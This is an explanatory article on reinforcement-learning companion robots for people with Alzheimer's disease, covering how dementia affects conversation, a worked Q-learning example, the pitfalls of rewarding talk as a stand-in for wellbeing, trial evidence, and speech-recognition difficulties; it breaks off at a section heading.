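# Conversational robots for people with Alzheimer's disease: reinforcement learning and the risks of rewarding engagement

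## Dementia, companion robots and learning from reward

A conversational robot for people with Alzheimer's disease keeps a person company by talking, and usually has a face or a screen. It shows a photograph, asks about it, and chooses its next remark based on what it hears. In some designs, engineers write the rules for choosing remarks by hand. In others, the robot develops them through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for each, and comes to prefer those that score well. The score usually rises when the person talks. Most published systems that learn this way were still being trained and tested on simulated people in 2026.

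### What dementia does to conversation

Dementia is a lasting decline in memory, language and judgement, severe enough to get in the way of daily life. Several diseases cause it, most often Alzheimer's disease. Over 55 million people worldwide live with Alzheimer's and related dementias, with nearly 10 million new cases a year, according to Zhao, Lopez and colleagues (2026) in *An Edge–Host–Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise*.

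In the mild stage of Alzheimer's disease, a person can usually still hold a conversation, and a stranger may notice nothing for several minutes. The first difficulty is finding words, especially names and other nouns. The speaker describes the thing instead ("the thing for the rain") or pauses to search for the word, and these pauses grow longer. In the moderate stage, the person no longer retains new information, so they ask when lunch is, hear the answer, and ask again five minutes later because they have forgotten the exchange. They also lose track of stories halfway through telling them. An open question ("What was your wedding like?") requires them to search their memory and compose a reply, while "Did you dance at your wedding?" needs only a yes or a no, so carers resort to yes-or-no questions. In the severe stage, speech is reduced to short phrases, single words or sounds, though many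 people still respond to a tone of voice or a familiar song. Tiredness affects conversation at every stage, and the same person can be talkative at ten in the morning and confused by four in the afternoon. Other dementias progress differently. Some forms of frontotemporal dementia affect language first, and in Lewy body dementia attention can vary widely within a day.

Silence is hard for a machine to score in a conversation. A person who says nothing may be searching for a word, may not have heard or understood, or may not want to answer.

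People in care homes often have little conversation, even though they live among many others. Staff talk to residents while washing, dressing and feeding them, but much of that talk is instruction, and short-staffed teams can easily skip twenty minutes with a photograph album. The available figures count people and hours of care, not minutes of talk, but they suggest that carers have little time to spare. *The Upcoming Role for Nursing and Assistive Robotics* (Christoforou, Avgousti and colleagues, 2020) reported projections that the European Union would go from about three people of working age for each older adult in 2018 to about two in 2050. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance* (Yuan, Hasnaeen and colleagues, 2025) described an already critical shortage of skilled carers in the United States, where carers typically give more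 than 21 hours a week for four years or longer.

### Robots that help through company

Christoforou and colleagues divide assistive robots by how they help. Physically assistive robots lift, steady or fetch, while socially assistive robots help through interaction, such as talk and gesture. There are two quite different kinds of socially assistive robot.

Animal-like robots do not converse. The best known is PARO, a furry robotic seal that moves and makes sounds when someone strokes it or speaks to it. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) tested it with people with dementia in group homes. Unlike PARO, talking robots such as the child-sized humanoid Pepper can ask questions that are too hard and misunderstand the answers. Many of the talking robots in published trials had a hidden human operator choosing their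 words, an arrangement researchers call "Wizard of Oz", so a good conversation in a trial report does not always show what the robot can do on its own.

Designers of talking robots have mostly borrowed their activities from two existing therapies. Reminiscence therapy uses photographs, music and objects from the person's youth to bring back early memories and start a conversation about them. It suits Alzheimer's disease because old memories tend to outlast recent ones. The therapy does not aim for accurate recall, and the robot in *Learning-Based Strategy Design for Robot-Assisted Reminiscence Therapy Based on a Developed Model* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) never corrects a wrong answer. Cognitive stimulation therapy is more structured. A small group meets for themed sessions, commonly fourteen held twice a week, on subjects such as food, childhood or the news. The sessions include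 word games and discussion, and the leader asks for opinions more than for facts. *Co-STAR* (2026) moved this therapy from groups to people's homes, using an autonomous robot that stayed for a week.

### Learning from reward: a small example

Suppose a robot and a woman with dementia are looking at a photograph of a seaside town. The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

The *state* is the robot's summary of her condition, which here is either following the conversation or lost. The *actions* are the things the robot can do. While she is following, it can ask a yes-or-no question or an open one. When she is lost, it explains what it meant. The *reward* is the score for one turn: 1 point for a short answer, 3 for a long one, and minus 2 for silence. A yes-or-no question always gets a short answer and leaves her following. An open question always gets a long answer, but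 half the time she is lost by the end of it. She then stays silent during the explanation and is following again afterwards.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the session, with later turns counted for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, *discounts* later rewards, making them count for less. Yuan and colleagues used 0.95 in their reminiscence study, so a reward on the eleventh turn counts for about 60% as much as the same reward on the first, and one on the fiftieth for about 8%. One reason to discount is that the person may get tired or leave before the later turns happen.

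A *policy* is the rule that says which action to take in each state. Compare two policies over a session with no fixed end. If the robot only ever asks yes-or-no questions, it earns 1 point a turn, and the discounted sum is 20. If it only ever asks open questions, write F for the return starting from "following" and L for the return starting from "lost":

$$F = 3 + 0.95\left(\tfrac{1}{2}F + \tfrac{1}{2}L\right), \qquad L = -2 + 0.95F$$

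Solving these gives F ≈ 27.8. The policy of asking open questions scores well above the gentler one, although the woman spends one turn in three lost under it. A designer could reverse this ranking by raising the penalty for silence from 2 points to more than about 3.2, even if nothing about the woman changed.

A real robot does not know in advance how often its questions will confuse someone, so it cannot solve equations like these. *Q-learning* gets round the problem by trial and error. The program keeps a table with one entry, Q, for each pair of state and action: its current estimate of the return to expect if it takes that action now and the best-looking actions afterwards. After every turn it nudges one entry toward what just happened:

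$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here s′ is the state that follows, and α sets the size of each update. Suppose α = 0.05 and every entry in the table starts at zero. The robot asks an open question, earns 3 points, and leaves her lost. The entry for "open question while following" rises to 0.15. The robot then explains, gets silence, and the entry for "lost" falls to about −0.09. Now it asks another open question, earns another 3 points, and she is lost again. The entry for the question rises to 0.288, but it would have reached 0.300 if she had still been following. It is slightly lower because the negative value of being lost now reduces the value of the question that caused it. Through this mechanism, the table settles near the true returns over thousands of turns.

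Learning from reward only works if the robot keeps trying actions that do not currently look best, which engineers call *exploration*. The common method, which the reminiscence study also used, is to take the best-looking action nine times in ten and a random one otherwise. In a fifty-turn session with a real person, the robot would choose about five actions at random, and some of those would be hard questions put to someone already confused.

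The published systems are not much bigger than the toy example. The reminiscence study sorts a person's condition by the relevance of her answer (relevant, irrelevant or none), her mood (negative, neutral or positive) and whether she is confused, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 states. A policy is a list of 18 actions, one for each state. *Causal Reinforcement Learning based Agent-Patient Interaction with Clinical Domain Knowledge* (2025) prints one such list inside the system prompt for a language model. Under that policy, the system comforts the person if she is upset but not confused. If she is confused, it explains, except in one of the nine confused states, where it repeats instead. Otherwise it asks an easy question, or a moderately hard one if her last answer was relevant and her mood is good. It never asks the hardest questions.

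### When the robot cannot see the state

So far we have assumed that the robot can tell whether the woman is following. In practice, it has to estimate this from the words it detects, if any. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). "Markov" means that the chances of what comes next depend only on the present state and the robot's action. The true state is hidden, so the robot keeps a *belief*, a set of probabilities over the possible states, and updates it after each observation.

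Suppose the robot estimates a 30% chance that she is lost, and she then goes silent for four seconds. If she goes silent in 80% of the turns when she is lost and, because she often pauses for a long time, in 40% of the turns when she is following, the estimate rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.28), or 46%. She is still slightly more likely to be following and looking for a word. For a speaker who goes silent in only 5% of the turns when she is following, the same silence would raise the estimate to 87%. A robot tuned on healthy speakers would therefore often mistake ordinary word-finding pauses for confusion. The calculation also assumes that the system detects silence and transcribes words correctly. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia*, a systematic review from 2026, lists a robot whose speech recognition frequently failed to understand the people with dementia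 who tried it.

The robot's guess about a person's mood or confusion determines what it does next. Where the reward depends on that guess, a mistake can also make the robot's score wrong. Simulation hides this second problem. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to act as a dementia carer, and they state that the person's true welfare is hidden from it. Part of the reward is the fall in distress from one turn to the next, on a scale from 0 to 3, where crying, groaning or covering the ears counts as 3. The program that plays the person labels its own behaviour, and these labels supply the distress score. In a care home, the robot would have to infer those labels from a camera and a microphone.

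### Talk as a stand-in

The worry is that a robot rewarded for talk will learn to elicit talk, which is only a proxy for what its designers want. They want the person to be less lonely, to enjoy the afternoon, and perhaps to remember her own history a little longer. A microphone can be used to count words, but no sensor measures these benefits. The stated aim of the reminiscence study is to get the person "to talk as much as possible" while keeping her condition as positive as possible.

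How much a person talks is a reasonable proxy for their wellbeing, since reminiscence therapy works through conversation and withdrawal is often a bad sign. But people also talk a lot when they are distressed, as when a frightened woman repeatedly asks where her husband is, and a man looking at a picture of his old boat may be content without saying anything.

An experiment with shoppers, none of whom was recorded as having dementia, shows how much the choice of reward can matter. *What you reward is what you learn* (Song, Okafuji and colleagues, 2026) describes a small talking robot that spent 12 days in a Japanese shopping mall learning which of six speaking styles to use. The method was simpler than full reinforcement learning because it tracked only how often each style succeeded, not states. When success meant that the visitor stayed for at least two turns, the robot used its fast, wordy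 style in 117 of 467 conversations, and 70 of those succeeded. When success meant reaching a proper thank-you or goodbye, the same style failed in all 8 of its trials, 5 of which were forced on the robot at the start, and the robot almost stopped using it. Eight trials is very few, and the two-turn reward led the robot to use a slow, brief style even more often than the fast one. Even so, the robot and its six styles stayed the same throughout, and what it learned to do depended on how success was defined.

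### Why simulation, and the exceptions

The reminiscence study trained its robot on 45,000 simulated sessions, which would take 123 years at one session a day. The robot's average score levelled off within the first 6,000 sessions, but even those would take more than sixteen years. Training also involves random turns, and long training tires even healthy volunteers. These problems help explain why researchers use a *simulated patient*, a program that stands in for a person with dementia. Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, found that most studies in the wider field of social robotics also train and test in simulation.

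The dementia-care studies mostly used simulated people. *A Simulated Experiment to Explore Robotic Dialogue Strategies for People with Dementia* (2021) did so for a robot that answers repeated questions, as did the reminiscence study. In their 2025 shopping-task study, Yuan and colleagues used a language model to write the simulated patient's behaviour, citing the shortage of real data. Six carers and four specialists judged the output of the 2026 carer model from Song and colleagues, but no person with dementia talked to it.

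Robots now hold conversations with people with dementia outside the laboratory, but this does not mean they learn from reward as they talk. Zhao and colleagues took their reminiscence robot into the field, where language models composed its remarks from life histories that families and carers had written.

The nearest thing to an exception is an older study, which concerns exercises rather than conversation. In *Introducing CARESSER*, Andriella, Torras and colleagues (2022) worked at a day centre with 22 older people who had mild dementia or mild cognitive impairment. A therapist first helped them through a cognitive exercise on a physical board. The system estimated a reward function from the therapist's actions, trained on a simulator fitted to each person, and then ran the robot on its own, updating its model of the person after each session. The team avoided writing the reward by hand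 partly because that assumes one function suits everybody, which they thought very hard to achieve for people with cognitive impairment. They also wanted to spare people the random trial and error of early learning. By the end, the robot's help matched the therapist's preferences, but deciding how much help to give with a board exercise is a narrower choice than deciding what to say next to someone who has lost track of the conversation.

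## Choosing the goal: talk, engagement or wellbeing

A team has to decide what a companion robot is for before writing its reward. Published work suggests four possible goals: how much the person talks, their engagement, a cognitive benefit, and their wellbeing. All four tend to rise together when things are going well, so the choice matters mainly when the person is upset, is happy to sit quietly, or has a visitor arrive.

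### Four goals and three afternoons

The amount of talk is the easiest of the four to measure, in words or seconds of speech. Engagement is broader and means being occupied with the robot or what it shows, so looking at a photograph counts even if the person says nothing. A cognitive benefit is better memory, attention or language than the person would otherwise have had, and tests can only detect it over weeks or months.

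Wellbeing is how well the person's life is going for them, including their mood, comfort, relationships and control over what happens. Researchers disagree about how to define it. In *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, Bradley, Shanker and colleagues (2023) describe one definition built on positive feelings and fulfilled potential, and another that splits wellbeing into psychological, social and emotional parts. They reviewed 16 studies of digital technology for people with dementia. Only two measured wellbeing and two measured quality of life. Most used rating scales for engagement, mood or agitation.

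The man with the photograph of his old boat is content and saying nothing. A robot that aims at talk treats his silence as a failure and asks another question. If it aims at engagement, it leaves him alone as long as its camera can tell that he is looking at the picture, and interrupts him once he turns to the window. A robot with a cognitive goal would also tend to interrupt, since he gets no practice at finding words by sitting quietly. If the goal is wellbeing, the robot would tend to leave him in peace, but apathy is common in Alzheimer's disease and can look a lot like contentment. A daughter who remembers that he never used to stop talking about that boat might want the robot to try to get him talking.

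A frightened woman who keeps asking the robot where her husband is would score well on talk, and probably on engagement too, because she is looking at the robot and answering it. A cognitive goal wouldn't help the robot decide how to respond, since no test will show what a ten-minute conversation did for her memory. If the goal is her wellbeing, the robot should try to calm her and call staff if that fails, even though she will probably talk less.

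Suppose a woman is chatting to the robot when her son arrives, and she keeps chatting to it. This is a success if the goal is talk or engagement, and if the goal is cognitive, it doesn't matter who is listening. Wellbeing includes her relationships, so with that goal the robot should fall quiet or show the photograph to both of them. The robot may even help if the son has run out of things to say, but there is a real risk that it will replace conversation between them. Bradley and colleagues cite a review in which 64 of 73 studies used technology to replace face-to-face contact between people in the same place, rather than to connect people who were apart.

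In *Can We Talk through a Robot As if Face-to-Face?*, a small Japanese study, Kuwamura, Nishio and Sato (2016) measured several of these goals together. Three women with Alzheimer's disease in a group home each talked to a student in person and, in a separate conversation, through Telenoid, a soft, childlike robot that a student operated remotely. The robot conversations lasted longer, averaging 799 seconds against 709, because the women kept talking to the robot after hearing that the session was over.

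One of them, aged 96, took the robot for a child. She hugged and kissed it and asked what it wanted to be in the future. The students who watched rated her as more cheerful with the robot (4.5 against 3.5 out of 5). They rated the amount of conversation about the same, but its quality lower (3.1 against 3.8). A team could call the robot better, worse or no different, depending on which rating it picked as the goal.

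An older trial, summarised in *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* (Lu, Lan and colleagues, 2021), also found more talk without a matching gain in quality of life. Residents touched and talked to the robotic seal PARO more than to a resident dog. Compared with crafts, films or bingo, PARO slightly reduced depression and loneliness but had no main effect on quality of life.

### Does more talk do good?

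The case for rewarding talk depends on the therapies that robots imitate. Trials of these therapies used many different tests, so reviewers put the results on a common scale by dividing the gap between two groups by the spread of the scores. Researchers conventionally call a gap of 0.2 on this scale small and 0.5 moderate.

Cognitive stimulation, the programme of themed group sessions, has the best evidence. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health care, last updated its review, *Can cognitive stimulation benefit people with dementia?*, in 2023. It covers 37 randomised trials with 2,766 people with mild or moderate dementia. Most trials lasted about ten weeks. At the end, people who had taken part in the sessions scored 0.40 higher on cognition than the controls (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.55). That is about 2 points on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a 30-point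 test of memory, orientation and language, and Cochrane equates it with roughly a six-month delay in decline. Ratings of communication and social interaction improved by 0.53, though only five trials measured them. People's own ratings of their quality of life rose by 0.25.

A programme built around conversation can help people think and communicate better, and seems to improve their lives a little. The trials don't show whether the amount of talk caused these benefits, because they compared a programme with usual care or unstructured activities, and no two arms differed only in how much people said. Sessions also include music, puzzles, the company of other people, and a leader who notices when someone is lost. Cochrane found no clear difference in results between trials whose controls had usual care and trials whose controls had other activities. This hints that the content of the sessions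 matters and not just the attention, but Cochrane treats that comparison as exploratory. Only eight of the 37 trials tested one-to-one sessions, the kind a companion robot would usually provide.

Reminiscence therapy, which the learning robots copy most closely, has weaker support. Another Cochrane review, *Reminiscence therapy for dementia* (2018), included 22 trials with 1,972 people and found no important effect on quality of life overall (0.11, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.33). Quality of life rose by 0.46 in three care-home trials with 193 people, but five trials in the community found little or no change.

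Communication improved by 0.51 across six trials with 249 people, but mainly in groups. The evidence on communication in one-to-one reminiscence was of very low quality, so a designer who rewards talk in that setting is relying on the weakest part of this evidence. Individual sessions seemed to ease depression slightly (0.41, four trials, 131 people). A newer review, *Effects of Reminiscence Therapy on Cognitive Function in Older Adults* (Huang and Ye, 2025), pooled 14 trials and found a significant improvement in cognition among people with impairment from any cause.

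The 2018 review found no evidence that reminiscence harms people with dementia, but carers can find it difficult. Alarcão, Santana and colleagues (2025), in *Developing assistive technology to support reminiscence therapy*, consulted 713 family carers and 67 professional carers through surveys, interviews and focus groups. Many family carers felt unsupported and did not know how to handle emotional outbursts. Both findings can be true because a trained therapist in a trial is better prepared than a family carer at home. A robot may be closer to the family carer than to the therapist in this respect.

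The trial that comes closest to testing conversation on its own enrolled nobody with dementia. I-CONECT, led by Hiroko Dodge, recruited 186 socially isolated people aged 75 or over, 86 with normal cognition and 100 with mild cognitive impairment, a decline that shows up on tests but leaves people largely independent. Everyone had a ten-minute phone call each week. One group also had half-hour video calls with trained interviewers, four times a week for six months and then twice a week for another six. After the first six months, the video group scored 1.75 points higher than the other group on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, another 30-point test, according to *Internet-Based Conversational Engagement Randomized Controlled Clinical Trial (I-CONECT) Among Socially Isolated Adults* (2024).

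That result comes from only 56 of the 186 people. The pandemic forced the team to test by telephone, and the telephone version of the assessment leaves out everything visual. So the main analysis covers only the people who had already finished their six-month assessment, according to Alzforum's *A Chat Every Other Day Keeps Dementia at Bay?* (2022). On this test, the benefit appeared in the 31 people with mild cognitive impairment, with a large effect size (0.73), but not in the 25 with normal cognition.

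The wellbeing results are more useful for choosing a goal. In the first six months, the video group had 130 minutes of scheduled conversation a week and the control group had 10, yet satisfaction with social life rose in both over the year. Neither the video chats nor the phone calls changed anger, sadness, stress or fear. Kexin Yu, who presented these findings, concluded that even a short weekly call can make people feel more connected. The trial had no group without calls, so the improvement may have had another cause. Whatever the cause, the results give little support to the idea that wellbeing rises with minutes of talk.

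I-CONECT used human interviewers. Among the researchers who discussed the trial, David Morgan suggested that robots might one day replace the interviewers, but Barry Greenberg doubted it, saying that the benefit came from human interaction "with the full range of emotional expressions".

One trial varied how much people said to a robot. Tokunaga, Sekiguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Home-Based Cognitive Intervention for Healthy Older Adults Through Asking Robots Questions*, had 81 healthy people over 65 listen to short stories at home. Afterwards, 40 of them spent four minutes asking a robot as many questions as they could, and the other 41 just thanked it. After 12 sessions, the questioning group had not improved significantly more than the other group in recall, verbal fluency or general cognition. On the test of general cognition, the questioning group gained 0.5 points and the other group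 gained 1.0. Each person in the questioning group asked questions for about 48 minutes in total, and healthy people have little room to improve, so months of conversation might still help someone with dementia, though nobody has shown that it does.

### What the robot trials found

*Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 studies from randomised trials, with 705 participants, and pools 12 of them. Compared with usual care, the robots reduced agitation by 0.36 (four studies) and anxiety by 1.93 points on a rating scale (two studies, 102 people). They had no significant effect on cognition (0.09), depression (−0.20) or quality of life (0.05).

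The most encouraging results in this literature are for agitation and anxiety, and they come from trials of PARO, a robot that does not converse. Only a few trials tested talking robots. In one of these, 14 people in Japan played shiritori, a word-chain game, with a talking robot for ten minutes three times a week, while 8 others served as controls. If a robot can calm people without conversation, talk is not the only way to improve wellbeing and may not be the main one.

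The largest PARO trial enrolled 415 people in Australian care homes. One group had PARO for 15 minutes, three times a week for ten weeks, while others had usual care or a plush toy that looked like PARO but did not respond. Bradley and colleagues report that PARO improved mood and reduced agitation more than usual care did, but was better than the toy only at holding people's attention and getting them to talk. This is close to a direct test of whether engagement can stand in for wellbeing, and the extra engagement brought no detectable gain in mood or calm.

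Few other trials allow this comparison. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care*, a review of 16 earlier reviews, found that trials consistently compared robots with usual care. Someone in the robot group gets a visit, something new to look at and a break in the afternoon, and any of these could explain the improvement.

The same problem affects the most striking recent result. In *Social robot PIO intervention for improving cognitive function and depression*, Lim and Oh (2025) studied 66 people with mild to moderate dementia at day-care centres in Daegu, South Korea. Half had twelve 50-minute sessions with a robot called PIO over six weeks, and half had usual care. Cognitive scores rose by 3.9 points in the robot group and 0.1 in the control group. The difference is about one standard deviation of the changes, far above the average of 0.40 for cognitive stimulation led by people.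 Such a large effect in a study of 66 people needs to be replicated, preferably with a control group that spends the same ten hours on an equally sociable activity.

In another recent trial, Inoue and colleagues randomly assigned six group homes to offer PARO either once or three times a week for a month, with little help from carers. Among the 85 participants, symptoms were 1.98 points less severe in the three-times-a-week group, but the confidence interval ran from −4.10 to 0.15, so the extra sessions may have made no difference. Their carers' burden fell by 3.29 points, which was statistically significant. Giving staff a rest is worthwhile, but it is a fifth goal, which a care home may be paying for without saying so, and a robot could achieve it simply by keeping residents busy.

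Wang, Shen and colleagues still found it hard to draw general conclusions in their 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence-enabled social robots for facilitating social interactions in patients with dementia*, and called the evidence on whether such robots work "inconsistent and fragmented". The studies are also small. Ndurue, Jao and Akudugu (2025), in *Socially Assistive Robots for Community-Dwelling Individuals With Mild Cognitive Impairment and Dementia*, found 15 studies of people living at home, the largest with 66 participants.

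### Eight people and a robot at home

Most trials report scores from before and after the sessions, but not what people said during them. Co-STAR, the robot that delivered cognitive stimulation in people's homes, recorded the conversations, and Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) analysed them in *Factors Influencing Conversational Engagement in Robot-Delivered Individual Cognitive Stimulation Therapy*.

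Eight people with a clinical diagnosis of dementia, aged 59 to 94, each had the robot for a week. Four lived alone, three with a partner and one with his son. The robot was a Misty, a small tabletop machine, with a tablet that showed pictures and the robot's words as it spoke. When the person pressed "Start" on the tablet, the robot gave the day and date, explained the activity and said that it was not a test. There were five activities, such as naming famous faces and finishing proverbs. The team had generated all of the robot's speech in advance, and a computer in the home did all the processing. The robot adjusted its timing to the person's pace but did not use reward to learn what to say.

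The eight people completed 31 sessions in total. Two people completed only one each, and a man the paper calls Gideon completed eight, the most of anyone. Four recordings were lost to technical faults, which left 27 sessions to analyse. The sessions averaged nearly 33 minutes.

The main comparison, which left out yes-or-no answers, was between personal questions ("What did you use to do for work?") and generic ones ("What do you think curtains and lamps have in common?"). People spoke for an average of 17.3 seconds after a personal question and 10.07 seconds after a generic one. They referred to themselves in 67.8% of answers to personal questions and 29.2% of answers to generic ones, and expressed something positive in 29.3% and 13.5%, respectively. They also spoke a little more slowly after personal questions and used more words (24.3 compared with 17.3), but the difference in word count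 was not statistically significant.

Some of this comes from the questions themselves. It is hard to say what you did for work without saying "I", but you can easily say what curtains and lamps have in common without it. The longer answers are better evidence, since the grammar of a personal question doesn't require an extra seven seconds. Even so, the p-values need care. Some of the study's comparisons are between two groups of four people, and a rank test on eight people cannot produce a p-value below about 0.03. Akinrintoyo and Salomons report values below 0.001 for these comparisons, so the tests must have counted individual answers as if each came from a different person.

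People's answers got shorter as the session went on, falling from 18.8 words in the first 15 minutes to 14.7 in the second, and self-reference dropped from 42.8% to 32.5%. Akinrintoyo and Salomons suspect tiredness and suggest shorter, more frequent sessions. That is plausible, but the late answers they quote ("Yes, it was good", "I liked that") sound like replies to closing questions, which invite short answers from anybody. A robot rewarded for the number of words a person says would have the same difficulty telling tiredness from the effect of the question, and might push a tired person harder to talk.

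Four people did more than three sessions and four did three or fewer. In the first session, those who went on to do fewer spoke for longer per answer (18.2 seconds against 9.8), although this difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). They also expressed positive feeling in more of their answers (21.5% against 14.7%). But speaking took them more effort, as they needed 2.7 seconds to start, against 1.6, and hesitated about twice as often. This is a problem for rewarding talk, because a robot that scored the first session on length and cheerfulness would have given higher scores to the people who did fewer sessions. With four people in each group, this could easily be chance, and the paper does not give people's reasons for stopping.

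In another comparison, people who lived alone gave longer answers than those who lived with family (21.9 words against 15.5) and talked about themselves more. They also had more difficulty answering, saying things like "I can't recall" or "I don't know" in 8.8% of answers, against 3.2%. They may have had more to say because they had fewer people to talk to. Family members sometimes interrupted in the other homes, which would also shorten answers. These measures all describe speech, so they can't show whether the week with the robot left anyone happier.

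### From the living room to the care home

Everyone in the Co-STAR study lived at home, had the capacity to consent, and joined on the advice of dementia care managers. Care-home residents tend to be further into the disease. The finding most likely to apply to them too is that people say more when the question is about their own lives, which fits the care-home trials of reminiscence. A robot can ask "What did you use to do for work?" without any information about the person, but before it can ask about a particular boat or sister, somebody has to supply the facts and check them. In the severe stage, when a person speaks in single words, an open question of either kind may be too hard.

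In the Co-STAR study, people pressed a button when they wanted a session, so the number of sessions reflected how often they wanted one. In a care home where staff bring the robot in at set times, that number would mostly reflect the staff rota, and the team would need another sign that the person wants to be there. The length of answers would also be harder to interpret in a lounge where the television is on and other people are talking.

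Benefits may shrink as dementia advances. *The efficacy of cognitive stimulation, cognitive training, and cognitive rehabilitation* found that group sessions raised MMSE scores by 2.61 points in mild dementia and 1.31 in moderate dementia. In one of the PARO studies that Bradley and colleagues reviewed, people with less impairment and less agitation gained more, and the researchers advised reserving the robot for residents with low to moderate agitation. That would exclude highly agitated residents, who are among the people a care home most wants help with.

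In another study, by contrast, people with severe dementia who took part in group PARO sessions led by trained nurses kept a stable quality of life and took less psychotropic medication than the control group. A nurse in the room can take the robot away, hand it to someone else or change the subject, which may partly explain these results.

### Who scores wellbeing, and when

A team that chooses wellbeing as its goal will find plenty of scales. These are among the ones that dementia trials use most.

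| Scale | What it covers | Who supplies the answers | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of Life in Alzheimer's Disease (QoL-AD) | 13 areas of life, such as mood, memory, family and money | The person, a carer, or both separately | Life at present |
| Cornell Scale for Depression in Dementia | 19 signs of depression, including poor sleep and loss of appetite | A trained rater, after talking to a carer and the person | The past week |
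| Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory (CMAI) | How often 29 behaviours occur, such as pacing, hitting and repeating questions | A carer or nurse | The past two weeks |
| Neuropsychiatric Inventory, nursing-home version (NPI-NH) | 12 symptoms, including agitation, anxiety and apathy | Care staff, in an interview | Usually the past week to month |
| Observed Emotion Rating Scale (OERS) | Pleasure, anger, anxiety, sadness and alertness | A trained observer | About ten minutes |

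The Cohen-Mansfield scale counts repeated questions as a sign of agitation. If a frightened woman asks for the sixth time where her husband is, a robot that judges conversation by word count would record a good turn, even though a nurse using the scale would record agitation.

Quality-of-life scores depend partly on who fills in the questionnaire. People with dementia often rate their own quality of life higher than their carers do, and neither rating is entirely right. The person knows how they feel during the day but may have forgotten a bad night that the carer remembers. Staff usually know which residents had the robot, and may see the improvement they hoped for. Fan and colleagues judged only one of the trials in their review to be at low risk of bias from people knowing who had the robot.

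A robot cannot use these scales to score its own remarks. It may take a turn every twenty seconds, but most of the scales summarise days or weeks. They also cover things that happen when the robot is switched off, such as whether someone slept, ate dinner or hit a nurse while being bathed. Changes in quality of life also take time to appear. *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, a review of the claims made for assistive devices, found three PARO studies in which quality of life stayed stable or improved, and the effect seemed to develop over seven to ten weeks.

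A designer would have to work with scores like those from the Osaka group home. Staff completed questionnaires about the 96-year-old woman in November 2014 and again in March 2015. Over those four months, her score for attachment to others rose from 10 to 14 out of 16, and a mild agitation problem disappeared. She had talked both to students in person and to Telenoid in the same weeks, so the scores cannot show which helped, or which particular remarks did.

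Some ratings can be collected more quickly. In the hospital trial reported in *PARO ROBOT INTERACTION DECREASES PAIN AND AGITATION SCORES IN HOSPITALIZED OLDER ADULTS*, Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues (2023) scored agitation and pain every 20 minutes during hour-long visits. A talking robot could take sixty turns between two of those ratings. The protocol for another trial, *Use of a Therapeutic, Socially Assistive Pet Robot (PARO) in Improving Mood*, had a trained assistant rate mood on a scale of drawn faces before, during and after each course of treatment. A camera-based system could estimate mood every second, but its output would only be a guess at a trained observer's rating.

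A learning program can in principle work from a single score that arrives late, but it would get far too few of these scores in practice. The reminiscence robot needed thousands of simulated sessions, even with a score after every turn. If staff rated each resident once a month, a hundred residents would produce 1,200 scores in a year, and each score would reflect hundreds of remarks as well as everything else that happened to the resident that month.

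The scales can therefore be used to judge a robot, but training it requires a cruder measure. A team can adopt wellbeing as its goal and still reward relevant answers or a calm face turn by turn, provided that it treats the reward as a guess at wellbeing and has a person check that guess every few weeks. The team should also count visits. *I-CONECT intervention effects on weekly time spent outside of home* describes how staff asked about social contacts in every weekly phone call, because people remember one week better than six months. In a care home, the visitors' book would provide much of the same information, and would show whether a son had started coming less often since the robot arrived.

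## Inferring a person's state from imperfect speech

A robot that learns from reward has to guess how the person is doing after every turn, mostly from sound. Suppose it shows a woman in a care-home lounge a photograph of a harbour and asks who taught her to swim. She thinks for four seconds and says quietly, "Oh, it was, uh, our Frank. Off the boat." This is a good answer, but before the robot's software can score it as one, it has to detect that she is speaking, wait until she has finished, turn the sound into words, and judge from the words whether she is on topic, in good spirits and following the conversation. Each step uses the output of the one before, so a microphone fault can cause the robot to wrongly classify her as confused.

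### Detecting her voice

The first program labels each fraction of a second as speech or not speech. This is hard in a lounge because the television and the man in the next chair also produce speech, and the woman may be quieter than both. If the program misses her, the robot records no answer, or it records the newsreader's words as hers.

An early experiment shows how poor the audio can be. For *Speech recognition in Alzheimer's disease with personal assistive robots*, Rudzicz, Wang and colleagues (2014) recorded ten people with Alzheimer's disease making tea in a mock apartment in Toronto, guided by a remotely operated robot called ED. The microphones were fixed in the room, and participants often had their backs to them. In the worst recordings, the noise had about twice the power of the speech. Family or paid carers also talked at the same time as the participants, and the team discarded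 about a tenth of the utterances because the carer was louder.

The speech recogniser that Rudzicz and colleagues tested got between 5.8% and 19.2% of the words right during the task, depending on its vocabulary and on whether the team filtered out noise first. In sit-down interviews, with the microphone closer, it got at most 40.9% right. It did no better on the carers' speech than on that of the people with Alzheimer's disease, which suggests that the room and the recogniser caused more of the errors than the illness did. The team had trained it on newspaper text read aloud by younger adults. They also mention another home robot, CompanionAble, whose developers had to switch off its speech recognition by the second day of a trial.

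Speech recognisers have improved a lot since 2014, but the rooms they are used in are still noisy. Yoshii, Kimura and colleagues (2023), in *Screening of Mild Cognitive Impairment Through Conversations With Humanoid Robots*, asked participants to wear a throat microphone as well as an ordinary one, because throat microphones pick up little background noise. That works for one research session, but a care home would find it easier to turn off the television or use a side room. A clip-on microphone may be a reasonable compromise if the person doesn't mind wearing it.

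The person may also mishear the robot. Hearing loss is very common among care-home residents, and someone who catches only "who" and "swim" may answer a different question from the one the robot asked. The software would then mark a sensible reply as irrelevant. Most published speech data contain little evidence about this problem because researchers tend to recruit people who hear well. The Toronto study, for example, required normal hearing.

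### Waiting for the end of her turn

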